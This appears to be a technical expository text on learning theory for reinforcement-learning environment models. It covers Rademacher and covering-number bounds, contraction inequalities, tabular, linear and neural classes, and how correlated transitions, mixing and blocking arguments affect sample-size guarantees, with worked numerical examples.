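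Averaging over $h$ gives the theorem in its general form, with risk under $\bar d$ and empirical risk over all $NH$ transitions. The square root contains $N$ rather than $NH$ because the proof does not count the $H$ transitions of an episode as separate samples. The inequality holds at each step separately, so it also covers a learner that fits a different kernel for each step.

### How Rademacher complexity measures richness

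The sum inside $\mathfrak R_h$ is large when some model in the class has high loss wherever the sign is $+1$ and low loss wherever it is $-1$. If the class contains only one model, $\mathfrak R_h=0$ because the signs average out. At the other extreme, suppose that for every pattern of signs some model has loss $B$ at the plus signs and 0 at the minus signs. Then $\mathfrak R_h=B/2$, the complexity term is $B$, and the bound is no better than the trivial statement that the loss is at most $B$.

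The expectation in $\mathfrak R_h$ runs over samples as well as signs, and the agent does not know the distribution of the samples. It can, however, average over the signs alone with its own data held fixed. The result is the empirical Rademacher complexity

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_h=\mathbb E_\sigma\,\sup_M\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell(M;z_i).$$

Replacing one observation changes this number by at most $B/N$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies a second time. Dividing $\delta$ equally between the two uses gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all models and steps,

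$$L_{\bar d_h}(M)\;\le\;\hat L_h(M)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_h+3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2H/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

*A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (Maurer, 2016) states this bound for one set of identically distributed data. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) assumes only independence, and the proof is unchanged. The empirical version has a larger confidence term. With $B=1$, $H=20$, $N=2{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the term is 0.123 instead of 0.039.

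In return, the complexity adapts to the states that the agent has actually visited. For a class of two models it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_h=\frac{1}{2N}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big|\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\big(\ell(M_1;z_i)-\ell(M_2;z_i)\big)\Big|,$$

so only transitions on which the two losses differ contribute. If the models disagree about a single state and 20 of the 2,000 transitions start there, the complexity is at most 0.0011. If they disagree everywhere, it can be ten times larger.

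### A class of 1,000 models

For a finite class the agent can do without random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, one fixed model at one fixed step has a risk more than $\varepsilon$ above its empirical risk with probability at most $\exp(-2N\varepsilon^2/B^2)$. A union bound over all models and steps then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\bar d_h}(M)\;\le\;\hat L_h(M)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(H|\mathcal M|/\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

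With 1,000 models, $H=20$, $N=2{,}000$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm of $20\times1{,}000/0.05=400{,}000$ is 12.9. Dividing by 4,000 and taking the square root gives 0.057. If a model's empirical error is 0.10, its risk is at most 0.157, even if the agent picked it from the 1,000 for its low error.

For a single model at a single step, the same formula gives a gap of 0.027, so covering all 20,000 combinations of model and step only about doubles the gap. With a million models, the gap would rise to 0.070. Halving the gap requires four times as many episodes.

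The calculation also bounds how much worse the model chosen by fit can be than the best model in the class. The best model at a given step does not depend on the sample, so with probability 95% its empirical risk exceeds its risk by at most 0.039 at all 20 steps. Adding this gap to the earlier one shows that, with probability at least 90%, the model with the lowest empirical risk at each step has a risk at most 0.096 above that of the best model. This holds whether or not the class contains the true environment.

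Rademacher complexity gives a weaker bound in this example. Massart's lemma, the standard bound for finite classes, gives $\mathfrak R_h\le B\sqrt{\log|\mathcal M|/(2N)}=0.042$, and the total gap becomes $0.083+0.039=0.122$, about twice the direct figure. Rademacher complexity is useful mainly for infinite classes, where counting models gives no bound.

### Transition and reward losses together

Let $\ell_P$ be an environment model's loss on the predicted next state and $\ell_r$ its loss on the predicted reward, with both losses between 0 and 1. The weighted loss $w\,\ell_P+(1-w)\,\ell_r$, with $0\le w\le 1$, is also between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies with $B=1$. For the unweighted sum $\ell_P+\ell_r$, the theorem applies with $B=2$.

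The complexity of a sum of losses is at most the sum of their complexities. The two sides are equal if the learner may combine any kernel in one class with any reward function in another, because the best kernel for given signs does not restrict the choice of reward function. Maurer proves the corresponding equality for functions with several outputs and observes that the sum is often a loose bound when the outputs are tied together. In the finite example, pairing each of the 1,000 kernels with each of 50 reward functions gives 50,000 models and raises the gap from 0.057 to 0.065.

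Neural models usually do tie the transition and reward parts together. Liu, Yu and Wu (2026), in *Thoughts-as-Planning*, use a learned model to plan edits to a language model's written reasoning. They train it on a weighted sum of a transition loss and a reward loss, and one encoder feeds both predictions. Both losses are squared distances, so the theorem covers them only if the encoded states and the rewards are bounded. Liu and colleagues state that their transition model converges to the true dynamics at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ training samples. A complexity bound alone gives that rate only for the gap between risk and empirical risk. Convergence to the true dynamics also requires that the model class contain them.

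### From the loss class to the model class

The proof gives a bound in terms of the complexity of the loss class. Contraction inequalities bound this by the complexity of the class of predictions, which the designer of a model knows. If the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ times the change in a real-valued prediction, the complexity of the loss class is at most $\Lambda$ times that of the prediction class.

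For squared reward error, with rewards and predictions between 0 and 1, the slope of $(r-f)^2$ in $f$ is at most 2, so squaring at most doubles the complexity. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that the class of differences $f(s,a)-r$ has the same complexity as the class of functions $f$, because the term $\sigma_i r_i$ is the same for every model and averages to zero.

A transition model has many outputs. If its loss is an average of squared errors over coordinates, the scalar inequality can handle each coordinate separately, and the complexity of the average is at most the average of the complexities. Some losses do not split in this way, such as the Euclidean distance between the predicted and actual next states. For these, Maurer proves that

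$$\mathbb E\sup_{f}\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,\ell_i\big(f(x_i)\big)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\Lambda\;\mathbb E\sup_{f}\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_{ik}f_k(x_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on transition $i$, $x_i$ is its state-action pair, $f_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ outputs, each output has its own signs, and $\Lambda$ limits the change in loss per unit of Euclidean distance.

With ten outputs of equal complexity, the right-hand side can be $10\sqrt2\approx14$ times the complexity of one output. *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2019) reduces the dependence on the number of outputs $K$ from $K$ to $\sqrt K$, up to logarithms, for losses such as the largest error in any coordinate. The bound uses the complexity on the worst possible sample, not the observed one. This substitution is unavoidable, because Foster and Rakhlin also construct a class for which any bound based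 on the observed sample must grow like $K$.

For the log loss, the result depends on whether we treat the model's predictions as probabilities or as scores. If the prediction is the probability $Q(s')$ and the class has a floor of $10^{-4}$, the slope of $-\log Q(s')$ can reach 10,000, and contraction gives a useless bound. However, networks normally output one real score per state and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. As a function of these scores, the log loss has slope at most $\sqrt2$, so Maurer's inequality multiplies the complexity of the scores by only 2. Mixing the softmax probabilities with a uniform distribution can only lower the slope. The confidence term still requires an upper limit on the loss, but that limit no longer enters the complexity term.

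### Tabular models

A tabular model has a separate entry for every state-action pair. Take a reward table with entries between 0 and 1, and suppose that $m$ different pairs occur among the $N$ observations at step $h$, the $j$-th of them $n_j$ times. For given signs, the best entry is 1 if the signs at that pair add up to a positive number and 0 otherwise. Hence

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}=\frac1{2N}\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb E\,\Big|\sum_{i\in j}\sigma_i\Big|\le\frac1{2N}\sum_{j=1}^m\sqrt{n_j}\le\frac12\sqrt{\frac mN}.$$

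Squared error doubles this to $\sqrt{m/N}$. A similar calculation for a table of transition probabilities, scored by half the squared distance as in the three-state example, gives at most $\tfrac54\sqrt{m/N}$.

With 100 states and 4 actions, $m$ can be as large as 400. For 2,000 episodes, the complexity term $2\hat{\mathfrak R}$ for the transitions is at most 1.12, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. If the policies reach only 20 pairs at that step, the bound on this term falls to 0.25. The table still has the same number of entries, but most of them do not affect the observed losses.

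The number of possible next states does not appear in these bounds, but it does appear in bounds on total variation, which is the largest error over all $2^S$ sets of next states. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) bounds total variation for a tabular estimate, and its confidence term contains $\log(2^{S+1}SA/\delta)$, where $A$ is the number of actions. For 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, this logarithm is 79, of which 70 comes from the factor $2^{S+1}$.

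### Linear and neural models

A linear model predicts $\langle w,\varphi(s,a)\rangle$, where $\varphi(s,a)$ is a fixed vector of features. Suppose the weight vector $w$ has length at most $W$ and each feature vector has length at most 1. For given signs, the best $w$ points along $\sum_i\sigma_i\varphi(s_i,a_i)$, which has expected length at most $\sqrt N$. The complexity is therefore at most $W/\sqrt N$, however many features there are. For $W=1$ and 2,000 episodes, this bound is 0.022.

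For a model with $K$ outputs, where $W$ now limits the square root of the sum of all squared weights, Maurer obtains the bound $W\sqrt{K/N}$. This is 0.071 for a next state with ten coordinates. If the loss is the Euclidean prediction error, capped at 1, vector contraction multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{2}$, giving 0.10. The complexity term in the theorem is twice that, or 0.20.

The same tools bound the complexity of neural networks with one hidden layer. Suppose each hidden unit computes $\max(0,\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $w$ has length at most $W$ and the input $x$ has length at most 1, and the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most $V$. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ has slope at most 1, so by contraction, applying it does not increase the complexity of the linear functions $\langle w,x\rangle$. A weighted combination of hidden units can fit the random signs at most $V$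 times as well as the best single unit or its negative, and allowing negatives multiplies the bound by 2. The complexity is therefore at most $2VW/\sqrt N$, whatever the width of the layer.

Each additional layer whose incoming weights satisfy the same limit multiplies the bound by another $2V$. With $V=W=2$ and 2,000 episodes, the bound is 0.18 for one hidden layer, 0.72 for two and 2.9 for three. It doesn't depend on the width of the layers, and it grows with depth only when $V$ exceeds 1/2.

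Covering numbers offer another route, which counts parameters in place of weight sizes. The covering number at scale $\varepsilon$ is the number of functions needed so that every member of the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. Suppose a model has $p$ parameters between $-1$ and 1, and its loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ times the largest change in any parameter. A grid with about $(\Lambda/\varepsilon)^p$ points covers the class. Applying the finite-class bound to the grid, and allowing $\varepsilon$ for the move to the grid and $\varepsilon$ for the move back, gives a gap of at most

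$$2\varepsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{p\log(\Lambda/\varepsilon)+\log(H/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 100 parameters, $\Lambda=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the other values as before, the gap is 0.50. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained networks with four layers of 200 units on simulated robots. A network of that size has 120,000 weights between those layers alone, and the formula gives a gap of about 17.

Chaining refines this argument by using covers at many scales at once. In the form that Foster and Rakhlin quote, for losses between 0 and 1,

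$$\hat{\mathfrak R}\;\le\;\inf_{\alpha>0}\Big\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt N}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\log\mathcal N_2(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal N_2(\varepsilon)$ is the covering number when the root-mean-square difference on the sample measures distance. With a single grid, the best $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $N$ grows, and the gap falls like $\sqrt{p\log N/N}$; chaining removes the $\log N$. But its constant is large. For the model with 100 parameters, the same grids give a complexity of at most 6.3, so a single grid is far better at this sample size.

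Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems*, study differential equations in which a network supplies an unknown term. They use a covering of the parameters to bound the gap from independent observations for all networks of a fixed size at once, so the bound also covers a network whose training stopped early. They add a separate term, which more data would not reduce, for the difference between that network's training loss and the lowest possible one.

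### The lemma of Qian, Storkey and He

The value-function bound of Qian and colleagues rests on the same symmetrisation proof. They assume that, at each step $h$, the states $s_h^1,\dots,s_h^N$ reached in the different episodes are independent, and that $s_h^i$ follows the state distribution of the policy used in episode $i$. The distributions may differ. Let $\bar{\mathcal D}_h$ be their average. Their Lemma 5 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta/(2H)$,

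$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big[\mathbb E_{s\sim\bar{\mathcal D}_h}Q_h^*(s,a_h^\pi)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^NQ_h^*(s_h^i,a_h^\pi)\Big]\le2\,\mathfrak R_h(\mathcal Q_\Pi)+H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2H/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the best return obtainable from step $h$ onwards after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_h^\pi$ is the action policy $\pi$ takes. The class $\mathcal Q_\Pi$ consists of the functions $s\mapsto Q_h^*(s,a_h^\pi)$ for policies $\pi$ in a set $\Pi$. The largest possible value, $H$, replaces $B$. For $H=20$, $N=2{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the confidence term is 0.82, or about 4% of the range.

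The lemma bounds a class of value functions, not a class of environment models, and involves no learned transition kernel or reward function. These functions all use the true optimal values and differ only in the policy that chooses the action, so $\mathfrak R_h(\mathcal Q_\Pi)$ measures the richness of the policies.

Replacing $Q_h^*(s,a_h^\pi)$ with the loss $\ell(M;s,a,r,s')$ gives a bound for environment models. The supremum then runs over models, the whole transition must be independent across episodes, and $\bar{\mathcal D}_h$ becomes the average distribution $\bar d_h$ of state-action pairs. The range $H$ becomes $B$, and every line of the proof still holds. The new bound is easier to use because an agent can compute a model's loss from the transitions it has recorded, but does not know $Q_h^*$. Qian and colleagues use an approximate value function in place of $Q_h^*$. If its error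 is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, this adds $2H\epsilon$ to their final bound.

Duan, Jin and Li (2021) analyse a further difficulty with learned value functions in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, for data that are independent at each step. They measure the Bellman error, the squared difference between a function's value at one step and the reward plus its expected value at the next. With only one observed next state, the natural estimate of this error also includes the variance of the next value, which depends on the function being tested. If the agent can draw two next states from the same state and action, it can subtract the variance, and a Rademacher bound follows. Duan and colleagues prove that with one draw and no further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a small excess error unless the sample size grows polynomially with the number of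 states. A model that predicts the next state's distribution avoids this problem under the log loss or the squared loss, because the noise term in each loss is the same for every model.

### Agents that learn between episodes

The main objection to all these bounds is that a learning agent's episodes are not independent. In the three-state example, one agent waits in every later episode if its first one fails. Replacing its first observation can change all the later ones, so $\Phi$ may change by far more than $B/N$. Swapping the first observation with its ghost also fails, because the later observations depend on the original one. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) identifies the same obstacle. The real and ghost samples can have different joint distributions, so their two complexities no longer combine into $2\mathfrak R$.

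Qian and colleagues cite earlier work for their independence assumption, including *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019). That paper warns that updating the policy during training creates "complex dependencies". It addresses this by writing each episode as a deterministic function of the policy and of random noise drawn beforehand. Even when the noise is independent across episodes, the states are not, because the policy that turns noise into states depends on earlier episodes.

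Episodes are independent when the policy is fixed in advance, or when an agent runs a batch of them without updating its policy. Given everything that happened before the batch, its episodes are independent and identically distributed. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* collects fresh batches of this kind because its estimators need a fixed distribution. If the last 200 of the 2,000 episodes form such a batch, the bound for 1,000 models applies only to those 200, under that policy's visitation distribution. The gap grows from 0.057 to 0.18 because the other 1,800 episodes no longer count.

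## Correlated transitions within one trajectory

An agent that runs $N$ episodes of $H$ steps records $NH$ transitions, but the bound for independent episodes shrinks only as $N$ grows. Whether a bound can also shrink as $H$ grows depends on how much new information each further step in an episode provides.

Suppose each episode starts in one of 100 equally likely rooms, and the agent never leaves that room. Each step gives a reward of 1 with a probability that depends on the room, and 0 otherwise. A tabular model estimates each room's probability by the average reward observed there, and uses 1/2 for rooms the agent has never entered. After 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, the agent has 100,000 transitions. The chance that it has missed any given room is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$, so on average the model has no data on about 37 of the rooms. If the room were instead drawn independently for each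 transition, the same number of transitions would almost certainly include about 1,000 from every room.

The table splits the expected squared error of the estimated probabilities into the part from unseen rooms and the part from rooms the agent has entered. The errors are upper limits for episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Episodes | Share of rooms unseen | Error from unseen rooms | Error from seen rooms |
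|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.092 | 0.00012 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.012 | 0.00010 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.000011 | 0.000028 |
| 2,000 | under 0.0001% | under 0.000001 | 0.000013 |

Making the episodes ten times longer would divide the last column by ten and leave the others unchanged. So $N$ determines how many rooms the agent has seen, while $NH$ determines how precisely it knows them. Unseen rooms account for most of the error up to about 900 episodes. After that, nearly every transition helps reduce the error.

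### Error on visited states and expected error

A model can have a small error on the states the agent visited but a large expected error under the visitation distribution. Readers can easily mistake a bound on the first error for a bound on the second, because the two bounds shrink at the same rate when the data are independent.

Let $x_t$ be the $t$-th recorded state-action pair and $y_t$ the quantity to predict, such as the reward or one coordinate of the next state. Let $f^*(x_t)$ be its true mean. The noise $w_t=y_t-f^*(x_t)$ averages zero given everything up to and including $x_t$, however strongly $x_t$ depends on earlier states. This makes the noise a martingale difference. Suppose the learner picks the function $\hat f$ with the smallest total squared error from a finite class $\mathcal M$ that contains $f^*$. Writing $g=\hat f-f^*$ and expanding the squares gives

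$$\sum_t g(x_t)^2\le 2\sum_t w_t\,g(x_t),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \sum_t g(x_t)^2\le\sum_t\big(4w_t\,g(x_t)-g(x_t)^2\big).$$

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, call the largest average value of the last expression over the class its martingale offset complexity. It stays small because a function $g$ that magnifies the noise also increases the term subtracted. For a finite class the calculation is short. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ given the past, then for each fixed $g$ the exponential of $\tfrac{1}{8\sigma^2}$ times that sum has expected value at most 1. A union bound over the class then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

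$$\frac1{NH}\sum_t g(x_t)^2\;\le\;\frac{8\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{NH}.$$

For 1,000 models, rewards between 0 and 1 (so $\sigma=1/2$), 100,000 transitions and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.0002. The argument assumes neither mixing nor independence, and it also holds in the locked rooms, but it gives no information about the 37 rooms the agent never entered.

To bound the expected error, one must rule out that a bad model looks good because the agent happened to visit the states where it is accurate. Let $Z_i$ be the average of $g(x_t)^2$ over episode $i$, and suppose that $Z_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and that the episodes are independent. If its expected value, averaged over the episodes, is $\mu$, then by Chernoff's inequality the observed average falls below $\mu/2$ with probability at most $e^{-N\mu/8}$. Combining this with the bound on visited states gives, with probability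 at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\mu\;\le\;\frac{16\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{NH}+\frac{8\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Longer episodes reduce only the first term. With 1,000 models in the class, the second term is 0.79 for 100 episodes and 0.04 for 2,000, whatever the value of $H$. It shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$ because we assume that the class contains the true model. No argument that covers every environment can replace $N$ by $NH$ in this term, because of the locked rooms.

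### Mixing and Yu's blocking argument

The agent needs fewer fresh starts if each trajectory forgets where it has been. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, measure forgetting by the coefficient

$$\beta(k)=\sup_n\ \mathbb E_{\text{past}}\Big[\sup_{A}\big|\Pr(A\mid \text{past up to } n)-\Pr(A)\big|\Big],$$

where $A$ ranges over events from time $n+k$ onwards. It is the total variation distance between the future with and without knowledge of the past, averaged over pasts. A process is β-mixing if $\beta(k)$ tends to zero. The stricter φ-mixing coefficient takes the worst past instead of the average. In a locked room, the past reveals the room for good, so $\beta(k)=0.99$ for every $k$ within an episode.

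If the doors are unlocked, then at each step, with probability 0.02, the agent moves to a room chosen at random from all 100. Then $\beta(k)=0.99\times0.98^k$, which first drops below 1/4 at $k=69$, so the mixing time is 69 steps by the usual convention.

The blocking argument, which Bernstein introduced in 1927 and Yu developed in 1994, turns such a coefficient into a generalisation bound. We cut a trajectory of $T$ transitions into $2\mu$ consecutive blocks of length $a$ and keep every other block, so that $a$ steps separate each kept block from the next. We then replace the kept blocks with $\mu$ independent blocks, each with the same distribution as the block it replaces. By Yu's lemma, as Mohri and Rostamizadeh state it, this changes the expected value of any function of the blocks by at most $(\mu-1)B\,\beta(a)$, where $B$ bounds the function's absolute value. The factor $\mu-1$ arises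 because we can make the blocks independent one at a time, in $\mu-1$ steps that each change the expected value by at most $B\,\beta(a)$.

The next step applies the lemma to the function that equals 1 if some model in the class has a risk more than $\varepsilon$ above its empirical risk, and 0 otherwise. The probability that this function equals 1 is at most its value for independent blocks plus $(\mu-1)\beta(a)$. The symmetrisation proof or a union bound then applies to the independent blocks. The same argument works for the blocks left out, and averaging the two halves extends the result to the whole trajectory. The effective sample size is $\mu$, the number of independent blocks.

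Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, use a variant that takes every $a$-th transition instead of whole blocks. This gives $a$ interleaved subsequences of $T/a$ transitions each, so the effective sample size is $T/a$. For the unlocked rooms, take one trajectory of $T=100{,}000$ steps, 1,000 models, losses between 0 and 1, and $\delta=0.05$. With $a=800$, the mixing penalties of all 800 subsequences add up to at most $T\beta(a)=0.0095$. The remaining failure probability allows a gap between risk and empirical risk of

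$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(800\times1{,}000/0.0405\big)}{2\times125}}=0.26.$$

With 100,000 independent transitions, the gap would be 0.007. The trajectory counts as only 125 observations, fewer than the roughly 1,450 given by dividing 100,000 by the mixing time, because the spacing must exceed the mixing time by a logarithmic factor. This factor is needed because the penalty accumulates over the whole trajectory. With a spacing of 700 steps, the penalty alone would be 0.07, which exceeds the allowed failure probability.

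Mohri and Rostamizadeh also distinguish the expected error on the next point of the same trajectory from that on a point independent of the training data. In the last locked room, the agent predicts the next reward well after watching the room for 1,000 steps, but in a new episode it has a 37% chance of entering an unknown room. The first error matters for forecasting a continuing time series, and the second for an agent that starts new episodes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh relate the two for stable algorithms, whose losses change by at most $\hat\beta$ when one training point changes. Discarding the last $b$ training points shows that, for losses between 0 and 1, the two expected errors differ by at most $b\hat\beta+\beta(b)$ on average. With $\hat\beta=1/100{,}000$ and $b=400$, the difference is at most 0.0043 in the unlocked rooms. In the locked rooms, the bound is no better than 0.99.

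### Blocking within episodes

An agent with several episodes can combine fresh starts with mixing. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that learn symbolic models of their skills, which predict, for example, when a stacking skill will succeed and what it will change. The model errs on a transition if it misjudges whether the skill could succeed from the starting state or whether the final state counts as success. The analysis covers models that make no errors on the recorded data.

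Their lemma concerns one episode. Take a spacing $k$, and let $m=\lfloor H/k\rfloor$. If a model's error probability, averaged over the episode, exceeds $\varepsilon$, then at least one of the $k$ interleaved subsequences has an average error probability above $\varepsilon$ too. Keep the $m$ transitions in it with the highest error probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$. If they were independent, the model would get all of them right with probability $\prod_j(1-p_j)\le e^{-m\varepsilon}$, and the comparison with independent draws adds $(m-1)\beta(k)$. For $N$ episodes, with a data-collection strategy that may change only between them, the chance that some model fits all the data and still has an average error above $\varepsilon$ is at most

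$$|\mathcal M|\,\Big(e^{-Nm\varepsilon}+N(m-1)\beta(k)\Big).$$

The effective sample size is $Nm$. Choosing $k=H$ gives $m=1$, which removes the mixing term and leaves a rate that depends only on $N$. This choice is valid even for locked rooms.

Whether a smaller spacing helps depends on the length of the episodes. With 1,000 models, 95% confidence and the mixing coefficient of the unlocked rooms, setting $k=H$ for ten episodes of 10,000 steps guarantees only an error below 0.99. A spacing of 1,000 steps lowers this to 0.099, with a mixing penalty of 0.00015. But if the same 100,000 transitions come from 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, $k=H$ already gives 0.099, and halving the spacing raises the mixing penalty to 4, which makes the bound useless. Part of this penalty is avoidable, because Yang and colleagues compare dependent with independent data separately for each model, which multiplies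 the mixing term by $|\mathcal M|$. Making the comparison once per subsequence, as in the calculation for the single trajectory, would replace this factor with roughly $k$.

### Linear systems

Slow mixing can even make learning easier. *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) studies least-squares estimation of $A$ from a single trajectory of the linear system $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is independent Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction.

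In one dimension $A$ is a number $a$, and the mixing time grows like $1/(1-|a|)$ as $|a|$ approaches 1. The states also grow, with a long-run variance of $1/(1-a^2)$ times that of the noise. Large states make the effect of $a$ easier to distinguish from the noise, and the typical error of the estimate is about $\sqrt{(1-a^2)/T}$. For $T=10{,}000$, this is 0.0087 at $a=0.5$ and 0.0014 at $a=0.99$. The error is six times smaller at $a=0.99$ even though $1/(1-a)$ rises from 2 to 100. Dividing the sample size by the mixing time would wrongly give an error seven times larger. At $|a|=1$ the system never mixes, and the error shrinks faster as $T$ grows, like $1/T$. For $|a|>1$ it shrinks exponentially.

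The expected squared error of the predictions is the squared error of the estimate times the variance of the state. The factors of $1-a^2$ cancel, leaving the noise variance divided by $T$, regardless of the mixing time.

In $d$ dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues bound the largest error of the estimated matrix in any direction by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(d/\delta)+\log\det(\Gamma_T\Gamma_k^{-1})}{T\,\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_k)}},\qquad \Gamma_k=\sum_{s=0}^{k-1}A^s(A^s)^{\top}.$$

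Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_k)$ measures how far $k$ steps of noise push the state in the direction where they push it least. The proof still divides the trajectory into blocks of length $k$, but without treating them as independent. It shows that, given the past, the states in a block are unlikely to be close to zero in any direction (a small-ball condition). The theorem assumes the true system is linear and no eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds 1 in magnitude. It also requires $T/k$ to be at least of the order of the numerator under the root. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) extends the idea to several trajectories and to linear systems whose next state depends on the last $p$ states. For $N$ trajectories of length $H$, the squared error is of order $pd^2/(NH)$ up to logarithms, with no factor for the mixing time.

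In these systems, unlike the locked rooms, one matrix governs every state, so a transition anywhere improves predictions everywhere. In *Learning from many trajectories*, Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022) study a more general case, where the states need not come from a linear system but the quantity to predict is a linear function of $d$ features. Earlier work by Dean and co-authors had kept only the last transition of each trajectory, which makes the data independent but discards almost all of them. Tu and colleagues keep every transition and find that the squared prediction error is of order $d/(NH)$ once $N$ exceeds a constant times $d$, the same rate as for $NH$ independent examples.

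Their extreme case is a linear counterpart of the locked rooms. Each episode draws one Gaussian feature vector and repeats it for all $H$ steps. The process never mixes, and each episode measures only one combination of the $d$ unknown coefficients. It measures that combination $H$ times, so averaging reduces the noise variance to $\sigma^2/H$. Somewhat more than $d$ episodes are enough to estimate every coefficient with this precision. With fewer than $d$, some combinations remain unknown however long the episodes last.

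The rooms example is also a linear problem, with one feature per room that is 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere. With 100 features, 100 episodes leave 37 coefficients unknown, and even a few hundred episodes leave some unknown. The small-ball condition fails here because a given room's feature is exactly zero in 99% of episodes, whereas a Gaussian vector is seldom close to zero in any fixed direction.

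With fewer episodes than features, correlation can greatly increase the error even for well-behaved linear systems. Tu and colleagues prove a worst-case error of order $d^2/(N^2H)$. They also prove a matching bound, up to logarithms and a conditioning factor, for diagonalisable systems with eigenvalues of magnitude at most 1 and noise in every direction. For 100 features and ten episodes, this rate is ten times the rate for independent data.

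### Nonlinear and misspecified models

For nonlinear models, Ziemann and Tu keep the martingale argument for the visited states and use a weak form of mixing to bound the expected error. Their theorem covers least squares on a single trajectory of length $T$ when the model class contains the true function and its functions are bounded. After an initial burn-in period, the error has the same order as for $T$ independent samples.

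The theorem requires two further conditions. The first, trajectory hypercontractivity, is that for every difference $g$ between a model and the truth, the mean of $g^4$ along the trajectory is at most $Cm^\alpha$, where $m$ is the mean of $g^2$ and $\alpha>1$. This prevents a model from concentrating its errors in states that the agent rarely visits. On a finite state space, the condition holds with $\alpha=2$ and $C=1/p_{\min}$ if every state has probability at least $p_{\min}$ at every step. If the models are assumed only to be bounded, $\alpha$ is 1 and the mixing time stays in the rate. The second condition is that the squared norm of a matrix of dependencies between pairs of time steps grows more slowly than $T$. The norm is 1 for independent data and of order $T$ for a process that never leaves its initial state. This condition permits processes that mix much more slowly than exponentially.

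This theorem can require a very long burn-in. For the unlocked rooms, $C=100$ and the squared norm is about 19,500. With 1,000 models, the theorem needs about 150 million transitions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every model's error on visited states is at least half its expected error. But the agent will almost certainly enter every room within 50,000 steps.

The assumption that the class contains the truth also matters more when the data are correlated. Suppose half the rooms always give a reward of 1 and half always give 0, and the class contains only models that predict one constant for all rooms. The best constant is 1/2. Its errors are $+1/2$ or $-1/2$ throughout a visit to a room, so their mean given the past is no longer zero. If the agent estimates the constant from 100 locked episodes, the standard error is 0.05 however long the episodes are. With 100,000 steps in the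 unlocked rooms it is 0.016, compared with 0.0016 for 100,000 independent draws, because the correlation multiplies the variance by $1+2\sum_{k\ge1}0.98^k=99$. Ziemann and Tu cite a lower bound by Nagaraj and co-authors, who showed that no method for linear regression can avoid such a loss in the worst misspecified case.

Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, reduce the loss to what the correlations actually cause. They combine blocking with Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of a sum as well as its largest possible value. Let $V_1,\dots,V_T$ have mean zero and absolute value at most $b$, and suppose that blocks of length $a$ are independent and identically distributed. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

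$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T V_t\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{v_a\log(1/\delta)}{T}}+\frac{4ab\log(1/\delta)}{3T},$$

where $v_a$ is the variance of a block's sum divided by $a$. If the $V_t$ are uncorrelated, $v_a$ is the variance of a single term, and the block length appears only in the part that shrinks like $1/T$. Hoeffding's inequality would put $a$ under the square root even for independent data. For the constant model in the unlocked rooms, the variance grows by the true factor of at most 99, instead of the 800 that blocking charged.

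The extension to a whole class holds for squared loss and stationary data that mix fast enough, provided the class is convex or contains the true model. The models' errors must also satisfy a condition on their higher moments, which holds for finite classes and many smoothly parameterised ones. Here too the burn-in can be long. For uncorrelated noise with variance 1/4, $b=1$, blocks of 800 steps and 95% confidence, the second term in Bernstein's inequality drops below the first only after 3.4 million steps.

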